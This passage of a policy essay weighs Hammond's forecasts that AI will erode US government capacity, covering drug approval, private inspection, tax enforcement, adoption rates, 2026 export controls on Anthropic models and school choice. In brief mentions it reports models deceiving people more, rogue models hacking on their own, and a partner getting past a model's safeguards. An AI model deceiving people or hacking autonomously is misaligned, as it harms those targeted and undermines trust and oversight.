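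Getting around the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is harder, because the agency decides which drugs companies may sell. Hammond predicts that AI will produce lifesaving drugs faster than the agency can review them, and that patients will turn to gray markets and to state "right to try" laws, which let people take a drug before its approval. Both already existed when he wrote. About 40 states had passed right-to-try laws by 2018, when Congress passed a federal one for patients with life-threatening conditions. The federal law covers drugs that have completed a small first trial in humans, but companies may refuse to supply them and have reported supplying only a handful of drugs a year. A manufacturer gains little from supplying a few desperate patients, and a bad outcome could complicate the approval it needs to persuade insurers to pay.

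Montana has gone much further. In 2023 it opened experimental drugs to patients who are not terminally ill, and in 2025 it passed a law to license clinics that sell them, as Hamzelou (2025) reports in *The first US hub for experimental medical treatments is coming*. This is close to Hammond's prediction, except that a state government is creating the alternative and will license it.

By 2025 Americans were buying retatrutide, a weight-loss drug that Eli Lilly was still testing, on a gray market that requires no license. Websites sold it as a research chemical. Jasmine Sun reported in *The New York Times* in January 2026 that American imports of hormone and peptide compounds from China had roughly doubled, to $328 million in the first nine months of 2025. AI had little to do with this trade. The buyers' only good reason to think retatrutide worked was that Lilly had run trials to satisfy the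 FDA. If everyone could sell drugs without approval, fewer companies would pay for trials.

Hammond attributes the FDA's slowness to a three-phase trial process that is "written into law." This is only partly right. The statute demands substantial evidence from well-controlled studies, including clinical ones, but the three phases come from the agency's own regulations. The FDA could therefore change much of the process without Congress, though it probably couldn't replace human trials entirely with computer models. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Hammond suggests that a nongovernmental body might approve drugs faster and in a more personalized way. Drug companies would presumably pay that body's fees, creating a conflict of interest that has a long record in safety inspection.

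### Cameras and private seals

Hammond asks Docker to picture an inspector from the Department of Agriculture who visits a farm every few years with a checklist. AI cameras could watch around the clock, write continuous reports and raise an alarm if someone sneezes on the conveyor belt. A private underwriter would sell the cameras, write the standards and award a seal that shoppers would come to trust more than the government's stamp. This is private regulation, in which platforms, insurers or certifiers, instead of a public agency, set and check the standards. Hammond calls it "sort of like the end of asymmetric information," meaning that sellers would no longer know things about their products that buyers don't.

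Hammond's example of a Department of Agriculture inspector is a poor one, because federal law already places the department's staff in slaughterhouses while they operate. Most other food factories answer to the FDA, which has to visit them only every three or five years. Continuous camera monitoring would be a large improvement in those factories.

But an inspection can fail even when the inspector measures the right thing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for 233 randomly chosen factories out of 473. For two years, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to those factories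 and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated some measurements without warning the auditors, and in the second year auditors earned more if they were more accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories they audited cut emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the worst polluters. The experiment left the auditors' instruments unchanged but changed several other things together, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fee alone.

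A sensor that sends its readings straight to the regulator prevents auditors from inventing them, but someone still has to act on the readings. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, studied 317 factories in Surat, also in Gujarat, that all had continuous emissions monitors. The regulator put about half of them, again chosen at random, into a market where they had to hold a permit for every unit of particulates they emitted and paid penalties if they fell short. Those factories emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Both groups had the same sensors, so the difference came from the permit requirement and penalties that the state imposed.

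The case of the Peanut Corporation of America shows what can happen when a company controls what others know. In 2008 an auditor paid by the company rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior." Salmonella from its products then sickened at least 714 people, nine of whom died. Moss and Martin (2009), in *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*, report that Kellogg had relied on such audits, while Nestlé had sent its own inspectors and rejected the company as a supplier. Georgia's public inspectors did no better than the paid auditor, noting only minor problems on repeated visits before the outbreak.

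Cameras might have caught the plant's leaks and poor cleaning, but they can't see bacteria. The company's own laboratory results had already shown salmonella, and managers shipped the peanuts anyway. The FDA got those results by invoking a 2002 bioterrorism law that lets it demand a company's records, a power no private certifier has over an unwilling client. In 2015 a federal court sentenced the company's chief executive to 28 years in prison.

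Hammond's underwriter would have a better incentive than that auditor if it also insured the company, because it would pay for its own mistakes. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, which has both inspected and insured boilers since 1866, is a good precedent. But food poisoning is much harder to trace to its source than a boiler explosion. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that for every salmonella infection a laboratory confirms, about 30 go unreported, so an insurer would never hear about most of the harm. The peanut company's insurer provided about $12 million for the victims after public health laboratories had linked their illnesses to one plant.

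### What private services still need from the state

A chatbot's diagnosis, a marketplace refund and a vial of gray-market retatrutide all reach the customer without an official's approval, so services like these can grow as fast as demand for them. But they are confined to narrow cases in which the provider gives advice, already holds the money, or sells to people who accept that nobody will compensate them if the product harms them.

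Utah's prescribing AIs and Montana's clinics operate under license. Governments deliberately allowed them and can control how quickly they expand, as Utah does through its stages of physician review. Their success could reduce doctors' work and increase the licensing office's.

Arbitrators and private inspectors depend on the state's enforcement. They can take over much of the judging and checking, as Hammond expects, but someone still has to collect an unpaid award or seize hidden test results. If the federal government became as weak as in his default scenario, these services would also lose much of their value unless they found another way to make people comply. His private cities could expel a resident who ignored a ruling, but that would do little for a victim whose opponent had never lived there.

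## Tax, enforcement and public services

Hammond expects the American government to lose much of the enforcement power that arbitrators and private inspectors depend on. In the September essay on the Foundation for American Innovation site, tax revenue falls between 2032 and 2035, audits become rare, and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can enforce only "a sliver" of what the law assigns to them. Between 2036 and 2039, families leave public schools for AI tutors and high-tech boarding schools, neighborhoods buy their own security, and Washington outsources so much work that it becomes "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts." After 2040, the country fragments. Many cities reincorporate as company towns, which fund security from land rents and scan every arriving car, while the military is mostly busy with separatists and lawless regions at home.

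Hammond's tax forecast depends on where income comes from. Employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and withhold the tax, so employees can't easily cheat. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of this income, compared with 55% of income that no third party reports. Hammond expects AI to shift income from workers to owners of capital, and AI accountants to route it through partnerships too convoluted for auditors to follow. More returns would then need audits, and each audit would take longer. He also expects the volume of AI-assisted activity to overwhelm other agencies.

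Schools and police face rising costs. When AI and robots make the rest of the economy more productive, wages rise there, and a school that still needs a teacher in every room has to match them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Local governments must then pay more or adopt AI themselves, and Hammond thinks many residents will leave before their government does either.

This matters for AI safety because even if the earlier stages of AI kill nobody, Hammond writes, they may upend "the very institutions we'll need during the stage that does." A plan to license or halt a dangerous training run depends on a government that can find the data center and shut it down. In Hammond's scenario, institutions could be upended even if AI remains obedient in the meantime. He told the Center for Humane Technology that an ex-boyfriend could set a perfectly obedient agent to harass a woman without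 end. One of his hosts, Aza Raskin, objected that newer models were deceiving people more, but Hammond thought engineers could fix this. If Raskin is right, the dangerous stage may come while today's institutions are still standing, so their present quality matters more than their decline.

### The forecasts so far

Hammond's first period, 2024 to 2027, has a year left to run.

| Forecast for 2024–2027 | Events up to December 2026 | Result |
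|---|---|---|
| AI produces the vast majority of online content | AI writes about half of new web articles | Partly right |
| News companies and Hollywood fight AI | The *New York Times*, Disney and others have sued, though some also sell licenses | Right |
| Companies automate routine office work | AI does a good deal of routine writing, coding and data work | Right |
| AI agents leak out and spread as malware | Hackers use agents to run attacks, and some models have hacked on their own | Partly right |
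| Governments rush to nationalize computing and telecoms | Governments subsidize and restrict chips, and Washington owns part of Intel, but most infrastructure is still private | Mostly wrong |
| Websites shut out bots and verify humans | Many sites block AI crawlers, but few ask users to prove they are human | Partly right |

The estimate for web articles is rough because it comes from an AI detector that the marketing firm Graphite ran on 65,000 of them. On malware, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. People chose those targets, whereas Hammond imagined agents loose on the internet. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, mentions "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents," which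 sound closer to what he imagined.

This is a decent record, but some of the forecasts were easy to make. Hollywood's writers were already on strike when the essay came out, partly over AI, and Reddit had already started charging for access to its data. More importantly, none of the forecasts involves a private service taking over a government function, so they are weak evidence about displacement.

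Some of Hammond's later forecasts are better tests of his argument, and parts of them have come true early. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, added facial recognition in December 2025. Flock Safety rents cameras to neighborhood associations that read license plates and can alert the police. Together, these products provide much of the private surveillance network Hammond expected in the late 2030s, except that the police are among its main users.

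Audits also became rare sooner than Hammond forecast. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the IRS audited 0.9% of individual returns for 2010 but only 0.25% for 2019, after years of budget cuts. In the first months of 2025, the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff, including almost a third of the agents who conduct audits, as the Trump administration pushed federal employees to leave. The National Labor Relations Board, another of Hammond's examples, couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because the president had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum. AI caused none of this, so rare audits in 2032 won't by themselves show that Hammond was right about the mechanism. His revenue forecast shows no sign of coming true early, since federal revenue rose 6% in the 2025 fiscal year, with tariffs supplying over a third of the increase.

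AI can help auditors too. Three days before Hammond's essay appeared, the IRS announced that it would use AI to help choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit. But a tax agency also has to act on the fraud it finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a study of a tax department whose model correctly identified fraudulent firms. Even after inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

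Mass submissions also don't always stop an agency from acting. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. The commission repealed the rules that December anyway. It could ignore duplicates, whereas a court must rule on every suit and a labor board must look into every charge. Hammond's forecast of overload is therefore more plausible for bodies that handle individual cases than for those that mainly write rules.

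### Who adopts AI faster

Much of Hammond's forecast depends on the premise that private organizations adopt AI faster than government does. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes the same claim about the federal government and predicts that the gap will widen, because agencies hold sensitive and badly organized data, have few technical staff and struggle to get funding.

AI adoption rates in business and government are hard to compare because they count organizations of very different sizes. In the Census Bureau's business survey, about 10% of firms in September 2025 said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The figure rose to around 18% by the end of the year, after the bureau widened the question to cover any business function. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies increased their uses of generative AI from 32 in 2023 to 282 in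 2024. Nearly every large agency now reports some use of AI, a higher share than among firms, but a department with 100,000 employees counts as an adopter even if it reports only one chatbot pilot, while the business survey includes firms as small as a four-person roofing company.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal adoption has sped up but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. Access is no longer the main problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar in August 2025, and the Pentagon opened Google's Gemini to about three million people that December. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, blames rigid hierarchies, excessive caution and agencies that don't work together. Chatbots can't fix these problems, which private competitors may not have.

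Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a reason to expect both government and private firms to adopt AI slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower work of reorganizing institutions around them. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Errors slow adoption further in high-stakes settings. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed about two thirds of cases. On this view, private hospitals and insurers will also move cautiously, which gives public agencies time to catch up in the areas where displacement would matter most.

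The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that people in high-stakes jobs already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Hammond has seen this in Congress, where he says most of the offices he talks to regularly use ChatGPT in violation of their own guidelines. The group also argued that AI companies can automate their own research first, and so build much stronger systems before the rest of the economy has reorganized.

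Both sides have a point, but displacement depends more on organizations restructuring around AI than on individuals using it. A staffer who summarizes a bill with ChatGPT saves an evening, but the bill still goes through the same committees. The private sector has an advantage because people can found new companies around AI, whereas Hammond notes that "we only have one federal government." This is a better argument than the adoption figures, which don't yet show how far ahead private organizations are.

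### The government's hold over AI companies

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

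Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. They probably relied on a rule that treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose such a restriction by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The legal basis is doubtful because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also describes the regulations as a poor fit.

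David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other companies' public models could also find.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it held the wider release until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by Hammond's own think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, although the president's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October the administration still hadn't published its testing framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open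 Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Hammond predicted that Washington would require safety tests of frontier models by about 2031, including tests of how easily users can get past the safeguards. Washington did so years earlier, but without Congress, which he had expected to take part. He also asks who will stop the engineers who switch on a superintelligence in the 2040s; in 2026, the Commerce Department intervened by letter.

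The June order is weaker evidence about the rest of the state. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a ruler's power to act without negotiating with society from the power to carry out decisions across a whole country. The order needed mostly the first kind, because officials had to reach only one company, which ran the models on computers it could switch off. Auditing millions of taxpayers takes trained staff, good records and years of work, so a government could keep control of AI companies while its tax office decayed. Even that control depends on there being few companies. Officials cannot recall a model by letter once thousands of people have downloaded it, and Hammond expects the safety regime to break down after 2040, when very powerful computers become common.

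The government also depends on the companies it commands. The trusted partner in June was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials acted on a private company's discovery. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic in a dispute over the terms for using its AI on classified systems. The Pentagon could risk losing Anthropic because it had another supplier ready in OpenAI, which signed its own contract for such systems a day later.

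A government has less freedom where it has only one supplier. In June 2025 President Trump threatened SpaceX's federal contracts, and Elon Musk responded that the company would retire the Dragon capsule, the only working American spacecraft that could take NASA crews to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. The data company Palantir may be building a similar position more quietly. The Center for Global Development describes Palantir's approach as "infiltration" instead of displacement, because the company adds its software to systems that agencies already have. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into a single Palantir agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. An agency that depends on one supplier keeps its legal powers and may work better than before, but it would struggle to switch to another. Hammond's reference to "competitive contracts" may therefore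 be too optimistic.

### Leaving public services

When people who can afford private services leave public ones, those who remain may be worse off. The economist Albert Hirschman described this danger in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers can respond to bad service by leaving or complaining, and those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so a failing school loses the parents most likely to make it improve.

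Hammond relies on competition and choice to protect people, but in the interview republished by The Cognitive Revolution he described how competition can break up a shared pool. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it $500 a year and the other half $1,500, and it charges everyone $1,000 because it can't tell them apart. If AI lets a rival identify the cheaper customers and offer them $600, they leave, and the insurer has to charge the rest $1,500. Hammond expects AI to make such sorting easier, and he compares it to rich neighborhoods with their own private schools. Competition protects the customers whom providers want, so it may do little for a disruptive pupil or a street with many burglaries.

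School choice provides some evidence. In 1981 Chile began paying private schools for each student they enrolled, on similar terms to public schools. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola (2006) compared about 150 municipalities and found no evidence that average results improved more where private enrollment grew more. The better students had moved to private schools. In Florida, David Figlio, Cassandra Hart and Krzysztof Karbownik found that public school students did slightly better as a voucher program grew, with higher test scores and fewer absences. Florida limited those vouchers to poorer families, so the program wasn't helping the richest and most demanding parents leave. More than a dozen American states now subsidize private schooling for all or nearly all families, which is closer to Chile's approach, though state legislators made that choice for reasons that had little to do with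 AI.

The effect on funding could go either way. Suppose a district spends $15 million on 1,000 students, or $15,000 each. If 200 students leave and their parents keep paying the same taxes, the district has $18,750 for each remaining student. But those parents now pay for a service they don't use, and if they help vote the budget below $12 million, the remaining students are worse off than before. Where public money follows the student, the district loses $3 million immediately but can't easily shed a fifth of its buildings and buses.

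Private security can work well for the people it covers. The University of Pennsylvania pays for a police force that patrols part of West Philadelphia. John MacDonald, Jonathan Klick and Ben Grunwald (2016) compared blocks on either side of the patrol boundary and estimated that the extra policing cut crime by 45% to 60%. Residents inside the boundary benefit even if they have no connection to the university. Residents outside it still rely on the city, whose budget would shrink if people with private protection stopped supporting it.

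Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, give a reason to think democracies will keep paying for public services. A dictator can stay in power by enriching a few supporters, but an elected leader needs a majority, and it is cheaper to provide something everyone can use than to pay millions of people individually. This argument works for clean air and national defense, which nobody can opt out of. It is weaker for education, which Goldstein and Salib also count as a public good, because once most of a leader's supporters have moved to private schools, better public schools win few of their votes.

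### Hammond's remedies

Hammond argues that government should respond by adopting AI faster and reorganizing its agencies, since an AI assistant alone won't speed up a slow procedure. He says federal rules for buying technology are mostly about avoiding risk, and he would let civil servants experiment first, then base the rules on what they end up doing. He favors stricter oversight of AI companies, combined with a "jubilee" that would remove much of the regulation on other industries.

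Hammond also warns that a government that buys too early can get stuck with inferior technology, so he says it should be a "fast follower" of private companies. This is sensible purchasing advice, but it will always leave the government somewhat behind and give the private sector time to win people over, so the remedy works only if the delay is short.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led in early 2025, came closest to the shock that Hammond thought reform would need. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that it was "obviously a huge mixed bag." He credited it with useful repairs, such as work on the Department of Health and Human Services, where incompatible systems kept staff from sharing files, but called it a bull in a china shop. He attributed its early attack on the foreign aid agency to the president's orders.

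The administration also closed some of the government's digital services. In March 2025 it eliminated 18F, a federal team of software developers who built public websites and tools. Later that year it ended Direct File, a free IRS service that nearly 300,000 people had used to file their taxes online that spring. Its users now have to file another way, many of them through a private company. Hammond argues that private services will draw people away from slow public ones, but in this case the government shut down a public service that was improving.

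Hammond regards Estonia as the model for an open society that survives AI. Its agencies keep separate databases but exchange information through a common system called X-Road. When an official needs a citizen's address, the software requests it from the population register, and the system logs the request. For many of their records, citizens can check who has looked at them. Most can file a tax return in a few minutes because the form arrives already filled in. Forethought calls this "government-as-API," meaning that software can request a public service as easily as a person can, which would suit AI agents. Private companies built much of the system, but the state controls its standards and can hire someone else to maintain it.

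The United States would find Estonia's system hard to copy. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and started almost from scratch after it left the Soviet Union in 1991. It also gives everyone a digital identity, which many Americans would resist. An American version would probably have to begin with a single state or agency.

Goldstein and Salib are more confident than Hammond that liberal governments will adapt. They agree that AI will cut transaction costs, but they expect this to help markets and democracies solve their problems. They point out that Marx foresaw many of the strains of industrialization but got the outcome wrong, because democracies responded with welfare states and broke up monopolies. They admit that institutions may need radical changes, and because their argument is about the far future, it is compatible with a bad few decades. The United States was slow to respond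 to industrialization. Congress did not create a permanent income tax until 1913, more than a century after the first American cotton mills opened. On Hammond's timeline, the government would have less than twenty years to adapt to AI.
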